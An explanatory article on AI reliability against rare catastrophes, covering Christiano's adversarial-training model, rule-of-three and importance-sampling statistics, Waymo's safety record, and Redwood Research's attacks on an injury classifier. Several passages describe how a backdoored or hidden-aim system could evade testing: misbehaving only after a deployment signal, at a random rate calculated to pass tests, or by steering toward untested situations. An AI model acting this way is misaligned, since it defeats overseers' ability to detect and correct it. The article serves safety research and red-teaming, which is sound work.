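# Training AI systems to avoid catastrophes that never occur in their training data

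## Why ordinary training does not rule out rare catastrophes

Developers train most current AI systems by running them on a very large number of situations, scoring what they do, and adjusting their internal parameters to raise the scores. The situations that occur in training, and how often each occurs, make up the *training distribution*. This process improves average performance. A chatbot that answers most questions slightly better gets a higher score, even if its answer to one question in a billion would be disastrous. If that question never comes up during training, the disastrous answer has no effect on the score.

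This is usually fine, but not when a single failure can do irreversible damage. In AI safety research, a *catastrophe* is an outcome so bad that it must not happen even once. In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives the example of a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Speaking to Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler, who led a team working on the problem at the research group Redwood Research, had in mind a larger catastrophe, in which AI systems take control from humanity and never give it back.

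Good average performance is weak protection against rare catastrophes. If cars drive safely on 999,999 of every million trips, a fleet making a million trips a day still has about one catastrophe a day. Better protection would be a *worst-case guarantee*, meaning a justified claim that a system never fails catastrophically on any input in a stated range. Having a careful judge approve every action in advance would avoid the problem, but Ziegler points out that careful judgement may require many people or many extra runs of the AI system, which is too expensive for everyday use. The trained system therefore has to get things right by itself every time, or very nearly every time.

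### Three ways for a catastrophe to be missing from training

The simplest reason a dangerous situation can be missing from the training data is that it belongs to the training distribution but is too rare to have been sampled. Suppose a certain kind of nearly invisible obstacle appears on one car trip in fifty million. Then ten million training trips have about an 82% chance of containing no example. More data of the same sort would eventually fix this, but collecting it would be expensive.

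Collecting more data of the same sort doesn't help if the dangerous case never appears in that data. This is a problem of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a system meets in training and those it meets in use. Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors*, another essay by Christiano, argues that some of this is unavoidable, because even after a heroic effort some features of a domain won't have appeared in the data. Learning theory offers some reassurance, since for some learning algorithms one can prove an upper limit on the total number of mistakes, but even a limit of one is too high when the mistake is a catastrophe. The limit also leaves open when the mistakes happen, and it holds only while the learner keeps receiving feedback, so it doesn't apply if developers train a system for a month and release a frozen copy. If reviewers check a random 1% of decisions, one mistake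 in the theorem corresponds to about a hundred bad decisions in the world.

The remaining possibility is that the system behaves well unless some condition holds, such as the date being later than any in the training data. If the condition never occurs in training, neither does the bad behaviour, so training has no opportunity to correct it. When the condition is a particular trigger in the input, researchers call the behaviour a *backdoor*. This category overlaps with unfamiliar situations, since a future date is also new to the system. But a system in an unfamiliar situation may fail because it has learned nothing about it, whereas here the system is as competent as ever but pursues a different goal.

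Ziegler described two ways a system with hidden aims could pass training and fail afterwards. It could wait to misbehave until some striking change made it clear that training was over. Or, if it could not tell training from use, it could misbehave at random, rarely enough to pass training but often enough to matter over a much longer period of use. Filan suggested a third way, in which the system steers the world into circumstances that training never covered and misbehaves only there. Ziegler replied that the steering is itself unacceptable behaviour, which overseers should catch. That is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the overseers recognising the steering when it happens.

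### What a clean test record proves

Testing before release seems the obvious remedy, so it matters how much a tester may conclude from a long run of tests without a single failure. Suppose each use of the system fails catastrophically with some unknown probability *p*. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To get a 95% upper bound on *p*, find the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

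(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It's routine in drug safety. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes it as the way regulators put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no trial patient had. A million trials without a failure therefore can't rule out a failure rate of three in a million. At that rate, 100 million uses of the system would cause about 300 catastrophes.

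The bound is a limit on what the evidence excludes, and it may be far above the true rate. A Bayesian calculation gives something closer to a forecast. Start with a uniform prior, treating every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* clean trials, the probability density of *p* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that the next *m* uses are also clean is the average of (1 − *p*)^*m* over that density:

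∫₀¹ (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)^(*n*+*m*) d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

So after *n* uses without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next *m* uses is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). When *m* equals *n*, this is almost exactly one half, so a clean record supports only about even odds of another clean record of the same length.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 100 million uses at that bound | Chance of at least one failure in 100 million uses (uniform prior) |
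|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 | over 99.99% |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 | 99% |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 3 | 50% |
| 10 billion | 3 in 10 billion | 0.03 | 1% |

Software engineers faced this problem long before machine learning became widespread. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derived the same even odds for hours of operation instead of trials. Civil aviation asked for fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Someone who starts with no opinion about the software, and wants even odds that it will run for another billion hours without failing, would first have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or roughly 114,000 years.

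Nobody really starts from a uniform prior, which treats a system that fails half the time as no less likely than one that almost never fails. A tester with good reasons for optimism will end up with better numbers, but the improvement comes from those reasons and not from the tests. In an example that Littlewood and Strigini calculate, a tester who has time for a thousand hours of testing and wants a median time to failure of a million hours must more or less believe in the million hours beforehand.

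Testing offers no better protection against a system with hidden aims. Suppose the system misbehaves at random, as Ziegler describes, at the rate that gives it the best chance of passing a million tests and then failing at least once in 100 million uses. That rate is about one in 22 million. The system then has about a 95% chance of passing every test and, if it does, a 99% chance of failing at least once in use.

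*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that tests can give strong evidence about common harms but only weak evidence about rare ones. Consider a benchmark of 520 harmful prompts and two equally likely hypotheses, one with twice the harm rate of the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result, meaning no harmful responses, cuts the probability of the worse hypothesis from 50% to about 7%. If the rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, it cuts that probability only to about 44%. If testing is limited to 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't even halve the odds of the worse hypothesis once its harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur audited eight test suites and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

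All these numbers are valid only for independent trials from an unchanged distribution. A million light rewordings of a thousand prompts are not a million independent trials. The bound also doesn't apply to situations the tests never sampled. If the system misbehaves only after some public sign that it is in use, and no test contains that sign, it could pass ten billion tests and still be certain to fail on its first day in use. Of the three kinds of absence, the statistics address only rarity. Cheap computing doesn't change this much. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after two decades and found that simulation had made far longer tests feasible, and that other doubts then became more important, such as whether the test set-up and the program that classifies results as failures could be trusted.

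Recent work relaxes some of the conditions. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that the next session produces a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. Testers run the system, record any failure, decide whether it is of a new kind, and stop once the bound falls below a threshold they chose in advance. The bound stays valid however often they check it, whereas an ordinary bound becomes invalid if people keep checking and stop when it suits them. The method also extends to cases where the test distribution differs from the one in use, provided the difference is known. However, a threshold of one in a thousand still allows a new kind of failure nearly once every thousand sessions.

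### Christiano's model of learning with catastrophes

In a 2016 essay, Christiano suggests that if sampling can't find the catastrophes, developers might be able to search for them deliberately and train the system on what they find before it encounters them in the world.

In Christiano's model, an agent acts in a series of episodes. Each episode produces a *transcript*, the full sequence of the agent's observations and actions, and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the developers also have a *catastrophe detector*, which he calls an oracle. This is a person or program that judges whether a transcript is catastrophic. The detector can judge invented transcripts as well as real ones, so training against catastrophes can begin before the agent acts in the real world. Once the agent is deployed, there is no time to consult the detector. Christiano judges a training method by the probability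 of a catastrophic failure and by the total reward if no such failure occurs.

Christiano also assumes that some policies (rules for choosing actions) never produce a catastrophic transcript, whatever the world does. The goal is then to do as well as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision, which may be somewhat worse than the best policy overall.

Given unlimited use of the detector, a simple procedure solves the problem. Christiano calls it "hardening" a learning algorithm. Before each real episode:

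1. Search through all possible environments, run the agent in each, and show the transcripts to the detector.
2. If any transcript is catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of −1, let the agent learn from it, and go back to step 1.

The loop ends because a competent learner makes only a limited number of mistakes before it settles on a good policy, and every catastrophic transcript is one of those mistakes. The number of times step 2 runs is at most the time the learner needs to find the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes. This kind of limit on total mistakes, which was little comfort earlier, is valuable here because the mistakes happen in rehearsal, where they do no harm. The assumption about safe policies is necessary because the loop could run forever if there were no catastrophe-free policy.

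Step 1 is impractical. An environment has to specify what the agent observes at every moment, so the number of possibilities multiplies with each time step. With ten possible observations per time step and episodes of twenty time steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences to try, which would take about three million years at a million per second. Real environments allow far more sequences.

*Adversarial training* replaces the exhaustive search with a second learner, the *adversary*, that looks for situations in which the agent fails. Christiano sets this up as a turn-based game in which the agent chooses actions and the adversary plays the part of the world. If the transcript is catastrophic, the adversary gets a reward of +1, the agent gets −1, and both learn from it. If it isn't, the adversary gets −1. Once the adversary has failed to win a set number of games in a row, the agent goes on to a real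 episode.

A failed attack by a good adversary can provide as much evidence of safety as a large number of random tests. In Kaur's illustrative calculation, an attack would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of safe ones, while the dangerous model fails on one prompt in a thousand from a fixed list and the safe one on one in two thousand. One failed attack is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 passed prompts. An attack that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence, however high its success rate. But for a catastrophe nobody has ever seen, these percentages are guesswork. A tester also can't put the number of failed attacks into the 3/*n* formula, because the adversary's choices aren't a sample of ordinary use. Importance sampling, which reweights deliberately chosen tests, can correct for this when the tester knows how the probabilities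 differ.

Adversarial training relies on the hope that if the adversary can't produce a catastrophe, the world can't either. Christiano didn't think adversarial training could work on its own, and he later illustrated why. Suppose that finding the *N*th failure takes 2^*N* seconds. The twentieth takes twelve days and the thirtieth takes 34 years, while the world, which is vastly more complex than any training set-up, keeps producing new situations. Some failures may also depend on inputs that no adversary can construct. For those, Christiano proposed letting the adversary describe a class of inputs instead, called a *pseudo-input*.

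In the comments on Christiano's essay, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected to the assumption that safe policies exist. If the world can do anything computable and the detector evaluates only outcomes, then for any outcome it would classify as catastrophic, some possible world produces that outcome no matter how the agent acts. For example, a bridge could collapse on the pedestrian whether or not the car brakes. No policy would then be safe in every possible world, so the problem would have no solution.

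One can avoid this problem by limiting what the world may do, or by judging the agent's decisions as well as the outcomes. Christiano already leans towards judging decisions. In his proposal, the detector should mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision, and only if its observations were plausible and people could fairly expect it to handle them. Shah accepted this but noted its drawbacks. The aim is now to prevent only the catastrophes that the agent could have foreseen, and the detector has to decide when an agent is to blame, which the essay doesn't explain how to do. That could be very hard when the agent is more capable than its judges. Christiano suggests that the judge should be a team of people and AI systems that is, together, more competent than the system in training.

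### Benign and malign failures

In 2018 Christiano narrowed the target further by separating two kinds of failure. In a *benign* failure, a system meets a situation it doesn't know how to handle and performs badly. It may behave erratically, or an attacker may exploit the failure like a security hole. In a *malign* failure, the system remains competent but uses its intelligence to pursue a goal nobody intended.

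Christiano considers it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case. There is no end to the situations a system might not understand, and although incompetence can be deadly when the stakes are high, it doesn't push consistently against what people want. Malign failures do, and Christiano regards them as an existential risk in their own right. He also thinks they may be avoidable, because training shapes only the machinery that does something during training, and a part of the model that never ran could not have become intelligent. A malign failure must therefore use machinery that was already active in training, under conditions that happened to keep it harmless. Researchers who could read a model's internal workings might find that machinery without ever producing the situation that triggers the failure.

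That would matter most for behaviour that appears only after a signal, where testing is weakest. It is still only an argument, and Christiano warned that it's subtle and easy to get wrong. It also depends on telling incompetence apart from competent pursuit of the wrong thing. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants and then searches through every possible strategy for the one that best fits the prediction. A small error in the prediction is mere incompetence, but the search turns it into competent pursuit of the wrong thing. Christiano hoped to make the distinction clearer by training systems to be *corrigible*, meaning that they leave people able to correct them, instead of training them to find the best possible action. He called this hope highly speculative.

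The narrower target leaves out many serious failures. Christiano's 2016 example of a catastrophe was a car speeding through a residential area. That may well be a benign failure, in which an unfamiliar street confuses the system, but it can still kill a pedestrian. For such failures, the realistic aim is a very low rate, which someone has to measure.

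## Finding rare crashes in simulation and on the road

A very low failure rate is easiest to measure in a simulator, where crashes hurt nobody and a computer can run millions of trials. Even there, random testing can take longer than training. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) and found a much faster way to search for failures.

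The experiments used two kinds of agent. One drove a car in a racing game, on a randomly generated track in each episode, and any collision with a wall counted as a catastrophe. The other controlled a simulated human body and had to keep it standing, starting from a random upright pose. For this agent, the catastrophe was a fall, defined as the head dropping below 70 centimetres.

The humanoid agents trained for up to about 300,000 episodes, after which the median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who ran 10,000 random episodes would have had a 91% chance of seeing no falls. Even a tester who ran as many episodes as the agent trained on would have had about a 1 in 15 chance of seeing none.

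### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

A second program can be trained to predict from the starting pose whether the agent will fall, so that dangerous poses are known in advance. This training requires many examples of falls, but the finished agent falls only about three times in 300,000 episodes. Uesato and colleagues therefore used records from the training of earlier versions of the same agent, which fell far more often.

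Each episode's record contained the starting situation, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the training procedure had added to the agent's actions, and whether the agent failed. Uesato and colleagues left out records from the beginning of training, when agents fail at almost everything, and trained a neural network on the rest to estimate the probability of failure in a given situation. Running this *failure predictor* takes far less time than simulating an episode.

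The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to the failures of its predecessors. Suppose the chance of failure is the difficulty of the situation multiplied by the clumsiness of the agent. Then an earlier version that is a hundred times as clumsy provides a hundred times as many examples of situations that are also difficult for the finished agent. The predictor may badly misjudge how clumsy the finished agent is, but it can still rank situations correctly by difficulty, and a search needs only the ranking.

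The search itself is short:

1. Draw 10,000 starting poses (or 1,000 tracks) from the ordinary distribution.
2. Run the predictor on all of them and pick the one with the highest predicted chance of failure.
3. Run the agent from there. If it doesn't fail, go back to step 1 with new draws.

Random testing needed a median of 1,000 episodes to make the car crash, and the guided search needed 5. For the humanoid, the medians were 110,000 and 33. The guided search cut the humanoid's computing time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

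Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler method, rerunning the situations in which the agent had failed during training. For the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, far fewer than random testing. But one humanoid agent passed all of these reruns and still fell in other poses. It had learned to handle the specific cases it had met without fixing the underlying weakness.

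### Turning targeted tests into a failure rate

The decision to release an agent usually depends on how often it will fail, and finding a failure shows only that it can. A test full of dangerous situations exaggerates the failure rate. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving less weight to failures in situations that are more common in the test than in ordinary use.

Suppose that all of an agent's failures occur in 1% of situations, where it fails once in 1,000 episodes. Its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. A test of 10,000 random episodes would have about a 90% chance of finding no failures. A tester who knows which situations are dangerous can run all 10,000 episodes in them and expect about ten failures. Random testing would need about a million episodes to find that many. The targeted test gives a failure rate of one in 1,000, which is a hundred times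 too high because dangerous situations are a hundred times as common in the test as in ordinary use. To correct for this, the tester gives each failure a weight of 1/100. The ten failures then count as 0.1, and dividing by 10,000 episodes gives the overall rate of one in 100,000.

In general, let *u*(*x*) be how often situation *x* comes up in ordinary use, *q*(*x*) how often the tester chooses it, and *f*(*x*) the chance that the agent fails in it. The tester runs *n* episodes in situations *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ and writes *c*ₜ = 1 if episode *t* ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated failure rate is

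*p̂* = (1/*n*) · Σ *c*ₜ · *u*(*x*ₜ)/*q*(*x*ₜ).

The expected value of each term is Σ *q*(*x*) · *f*(*x*) · *u*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) = Σ *u*(*x*) · *f*(*x*), which is the true failure rate. This holds for any *q* that is above zero everywhere the agent can fail.

Although any such *q* gives the right answer on average, some choices give much noisier estimates than others. The variance depends on *q* only through the sum Σ *u*(*x*)² · *f*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). Minimising this, with *q* adding up to 1, gives

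*q*(*x*) ∝ *u*(*x*) · √*f*(*x*).

If two situations are equally common and one is a hundred times as dangerous, the more dangerous one should therefore get ten times as many tests. Nobody knows the true *f*, so Uesato and colleagues used the failure predictor's estimate instead. They drew situations from the ordinary distribution, kept each with probability √*f* based on that estimate, and ran the agent only on the ones they kept.

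For driving, estimating the true failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time took 11,000 episodes with random testing and 750 with importance sampling. For the humanoid, it took 510,000 and 15,000. This 34-fold gain is smaller than the roughly 3,100-fold gain for the search because a search can stop at the easiest failure to find, while an estimate has to cover every kind of failure that contributes to the rate.

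Better estimates also help developers choose which version of an agent to release. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training, 36 had no failures in random testing and so were tied. The version chosen using importance sampling was more than three times as reliable as the choice based on random testing. The last version was not necessarily the best, because falls were so rare late in training that they had little effect on what the agent learned, and its reliability went up and down.

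All this depends on the predictor not overlooking a type of failure. In the worked example, suppose the agent also fails once in 50 episodes in another 0.1% of situations, which the tester doesn't know about. The true failure rate is then three in 100,000, but the targeted test still gives one in 100,000, and the tester can't detect the error from the results.

Reserving a tenth of the episodes for random situations would make the estimate correct on average, but any single estimate would still be unreliable. About 98% of the time, those 1,000 random episodes would include no failure of the overlooked kind, and the estimate would stay near one in 100,000. About 2% of the time, they would include one, which would carry a weight of ten and raise the estimate to about one in 1,000.

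Uesato and colleagues recognised the danger and designed the humanoid's predictor to give higher failure probabilities for poses unlike any in its training data. They also pointed out that a predictor trained on weaker agents usually errs towards too much caution. They could check their result against the humanoid's true failure rate, which they had established by running 20 million random episodes, but someone who needs importance sampling because random testing would take too many episodes can't make that check.

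### Taylor's "grain of truth"

*Online Learning 2*, a post on the Alignment Forum, presents alignment researcher Jessica Taylor's answer to how good a guess about the location of catastrophes has to be. It treats choosing a policy as a *bandit problem*, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and gradually finds out which is best. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) points out that nearly all work on such problems assumes a learner can recover from any mistake. Taylor's learner makes its mistakes in rehearsal, in a simulator or on paper, and then has to commit to one policy for real use.

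Each policy earns a reward of at most *b* per trial and carries some risk of catastrophe. Its payoff is the reward minus the risk divided by *τ*, a very small number that expresses how much risk is tolerable. If *τ* is one in a million, a certain catastrophe costs as much as a million units of reward. The learner wants to find a policy within *ε* of the best one, with at most a probability *δ* of choosing wrongly. If it tries *K* policies on situations from the ordinary distribution, a standard algorithm needs a number of trials proportional to

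*K* · (*b* + 1/*τ*)² · ln(1/*δ*)/*ε*².

The term 1/*τ* makes this enormous. As the tolerable risk falls, rarer catastrophes begin to matter, and they take longer to find.

Now suppose that for each policy the learner has a guess about where the catastrophes lie. The guess contains a *grain of truth* if it gives every situation at least 1/*a* of that situation's true share of the catastrophic risk, for some known number *a*. A perfect guess has *a* = 1. If a guess spreads its attention evenly over ten times as many situations as it should, *a* = 10. By testing in the situations its guess picks out and reweighting the results, the learner needs a number of trials proportional to

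*K* · (*b* + *a*(*b* + *ε*))² · ln(1/*δ*)/*ε*².

The second formula does not contain the tolerance *τ*. With *b* = 1, *ε* = 0.1, *a* = 100 and *τ* = one in a million, the squared term falls from about a trillion in the first formula to about 12,000 in the second. Making *τ* a thousand times smaller would multiply the number of trials given by the first formula by a million but would not change the number given by the second.

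The reason is that, if the guess has a grain of truth, the reweighted penalty in a single trial is at most *a* times the policy's average penalty. If the average is small, no single trial can produce a huge penalty, so a modest number of trials is enough to estimate the average. A dangerous policy could still produce huge penalties, so the method caps the penalty at *a*(*b* + *ε*). The cap makes the estimated penalty for a dangerous policy too low, but it is still higher than the estimate for a policy that never causes a catastrophe. Taylor assumes, as Christiano does, that such a policy exists.

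The difficulty now lies in finding a guess that keeps *a* small. A learner with no idea where the catastrophes lie could use the ordinary distribution as its guess. If the catastrophes all lie in 1% of situations, and are equally likely in each of those, then *a* = 100. If they lie in a millionth of situations, *a* is a million, and rarity is as much of a problem as before. If the guess leaves out some catastrophic situation, no value of *a* is large enough and the theorem doesn't apply. The learner also has to know *a* beforehand. It can't work out *a* from its trials, because if its guess leaves out a kind of catastrophe, no trial will reveal the omission.

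Taylor's learner has another advantage over a tester with a simulator because it observes the *risk* of each decision, as an overseer might judge it. A tester who sees only accidents has to wait for them, and in the worked example, even with a perfect guess, the tester would wait about 1,000 episodes for each failure.

*Online Learning 2* acknowledges that it may be very difficult to find a guess with a grain of truth for every policy and situation, and that the rehearsal is not safe if the AI system can escape from it. The learner must also know how often each situation occurs in ordinary use. A sequel, *Online Learning 3*, drops the assumption of a fixed distribution and lets an opponent choose the situations. The share of trials that the learner must spend checking for catastrophes still shrinks over time, but the learner again needs roughly accurate advance estimates, this time of how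 often to check.

### Do agents fail the way their predecessors did?

DeepMind's failure predictor is meant to make guesses about failures that are at least partly right. *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers* (Vardhan and Sztipanovits, 2022) tested it independently on a simulated car that had to brake for an obstacle. In the harder version, the road had a patch of varying size and position where the grip was different. In searches for 100 failures, random testing took an average of 22,252 episodes to find each failure, and the predictor took 36.

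However, they also found that the predictor's performance varied a lot with how training had gone. Agents don't improve steadily, and when a policy changes abruptly, its predecessors' failures can become a poor guide to its own. Making the policy change in smaller steps helped only slightly. Vardhan and Sztipanovits therefore added a statistical model of where failures cluster. They could update it whenever the search found a new failure, and it could also use examples from human experts. In ten searches on the harder task, this model needed an average of 6 episodes, compared with 24 for the predictor. It still starts from known failures, so it can't reveal a cluster that nobody has hit.

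The evidence that an agent's early and late failures are related comes from balancing, steering and braking, where a finished agent mostly has milder forms of the weaknesses it began with. Extending this evidence to a system that gains new abilities late in training would be risky, because the system's worst failures may require abilities that earlier versions lacked. The method would not help against an agent that behaves well until a certain date, because the training records would contain no failures of that kind. Uesato and colleagues also searched only the distribution on which the agent trained. Their method finds rare failures with much less testing, but importance sampling cannot find failures in situations that never occur in that distribution.

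### How many miles prove a car safe?

Real roads, unlike a simulated track, don't have a known distribution. The direct way to test a self-driving car is to let it drive, and in *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how long that would take. They started from the death rate for human drivers in the United States, 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a car would have to drive 3/(1.09 per 100 million), or about 275 million miles, without killing anyone to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

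That is the most favourable case, because it allows no deaths. After one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a car is 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance that the test succeeds if the claim is true, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

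*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such figures rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This matters little for the 11 billion miles, over which about a hundred deaths would be expected, but it matters a lot when the car is much safer than people. For a car that is 80% better, Kalra and Paddock's simpler formula, which leaves out the 80% requirement, gives only about 78 million miles. That can't be right, because even a car that causes no deaths needs 275 million miles, a figure that doesn't depend on the normal distribution. An exact calculation gives roughly 580 million miles, after which a car that is 80% better would have a better than 85% chance of being shown to be safer than people.

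When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, that project's successor, runs driverless taxis in several American cities and had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. The crash counts in the table are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The figure for deaths is the number expected over the same distance at the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's report.

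| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% fewer |
| Deaths | about 3 | no separate figure | too few miles to tell |

The evidence on ordinary injuries is strong. With about a thousand expected crashes, chance can't explain a gap of 841. Waymo's choice of comparison, including its adjustment for the many human crashes not reported to the police, could explain some of the gap but hardly all of it.

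The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the sort people normally report to the police. The second figure varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to judge from each crash report whether an ordinary driver would have called the police. They could calculate rates only for Waymo, because other companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

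RAND's test for deaths requires 275 million miles without one, so Waymo's 271 million miles don't by themselves show that it has nearly passed. Since Waymo counts crashes that other drivers cause, even a perfect robot driver would eventually have a fatal crash on its record. The national death rate also includes motorways, country roads and motorcycles, so it's a poor benchmark for city taxis. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to detect a difference in fatal crashes. Deaths and serious injuries often have the same causes, so the large fall in serious injuries is encouraging, but it isn't a measurement of deaths.

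Waymo also pools these miles across many versions of its software, and a version released last month has driven only some of them. Waymo recorded the miles while carrying passengers, so it didn't have this evidence when deciding whether to start carrying them. Kalra and Paddock had concluded that developers would need other evidence before release, such as simulation and tests of particular scenarios.

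In a test of this kind, Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put the company's software into the simulated scenes. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Like the DeepMind search, this test is efficient because it concentrates on situations known to have led to disaster. It also makes the same assumption, with human drivers in place of the weaker agents. Researchers can use it to check that the software avoids the mistakes people make, but it is poorly suited to finding mistakes that people seldom make.

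### Construction closures and other unfamiliar situations

Waymo's cars made a mistake of that sort on 5 November 2026, when three of them drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 in California (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In another incident, on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways starting 11 November. The department said that Waymo's cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo replied that the incidents near the Highway 101 site had caused no injuries or collisions, then suspended freeway trips in its other markets. *Waymo Is Banned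 From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the ban was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in California.

None of this contradicts the injury figures, because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. The company says it has driven too few freeway miles to include them. The comparison also doesn't include much driving in snow, because those cities get little of it. A tester who wants to apply the strong record on city streets to a freeway closure has to argue that the car's abilities carry over.

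The fleet's crash statistics are also less reassuring than its mileage suggests, because all its cars run the same software. Human drivers make different mistakes, so one driver's error is a poor guide to what the next will do. Cars with the same software are likely to misread the same scene in the same way, which may be why three of them entered one closure. If a new kind of road layout appears across the country, the whole fleet could start failing in the same week.

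More data would narrow these gaps but not close them, partly because the world changes after data collection ends. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, 2024) give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many data sets. A detector trained on them would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian. If the rider is moving at 15 miles per hour, that error could easily mislead the software that plans the car's path.

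ISO 21448, an international standard for the safety of automated driving, therefore requires companies to keep monitoring their cars in use for new risks. The California restrictions apply the same approach publicly, with regulators and the company responding to what the cars do on the road. This can work when a new kind of failure first appears in a mild form, as it did on Highway 101, but not when the first sign of the problem is a catastrophe.

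## Filters trained against injuries in stories and weapons misuse

Adversarial training is meant to find catastrophic failures before a system is released. In 2022, Redwood Research tested how reliable it could make a system on a deliberately harmless task, continuing a story without injuring any of the characters. Redwood treated every injury as a catastrophe and hoped to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced one.

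Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, built the system from two language models. The generator, fine-tuned on fan fiction, took three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. The classifier, about a ninth of the generator's size, estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury. If the probability was above a fixed threshold, the generator proposed another sentence, and after 100 rejections the system output nothing. They counted any sentence that introduced an injury and passed the classifier as a catastrophic failure.

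Human labellers served as the catastrophe detector. Redwood told them to count a sentence if it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or showed that an existing injury was worse than the reader would have expected. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death also counted. Redwood chose injuries because people can recognise them without special training. As in Christiano's model, the detector was available only for training and testing.

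### Three rounds of attack

Redwood trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled *snippets*, each consisting of three sentences from a story and a generated fourth. Most sentences in fan fiction don't describe injuries, so Redwood looked for passages where an injury was likely, such as those with the word "sliced" near a mention of a sword and no mention of bread. Labellers judged that 10% of the snippets described an injury. If they were unsure about a snippet, Redwood counted it as an injury.

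Redwood then attacked the classifier in three ways, labelling the new snippets and retraining after each:

1. Contractors wrote snippets on a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if they thought it contained an injury and the classifier put the probability below 5%. This produced 1,492 training snippets, of which labellers judged 46% injurious.
2. GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI, paraphrased the contractors' snippets, and Redwood kept only the paraphrases that the classifier accepted. This added 12,514 snippets, 21% of them injurious.
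3. Contractors rewrote snippets with the help of a tool. It highlighted the words that most affected the score and offered replacements, ranked by how far each would lower it. This added 4,904 snippets, 62% of them injurious.

Redwood compared four classifiers to measure the effect of each round. The first was trained only on the original data, and each of the others added the snippets from one more round. All four trained on the same number of snippets, because Redwood removed an original snippet at random for every new one.

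Redwood also tried to use a language model as the adversary, as in Christiano's game, but had no automatic way to check whether a snippet had fooled the classifier. A model that could reliably spot the classifier's mistakes would have made a better classifier itself. Instead, Redwood rewarded the adversary for writing snippets on which two classifiers disagreed. Often the disagreement was a false alarm by one of them, and the adversary kept writing similar snippets, so Redwood continued to rely on people to find the classifier's mistakes.

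### A very strict threshold

Redwood's classifier rejected any sentence with an estimated probability of injury above roughly 0.2%, whereas a classifier would normally use a threshold of 50%. Redwood chose the lowest threshold that had little effect on the quality of the stories. Contractors preferred the filtered sentences to unfiltered ones about 49% of the time, and 50% would have meant no preference.

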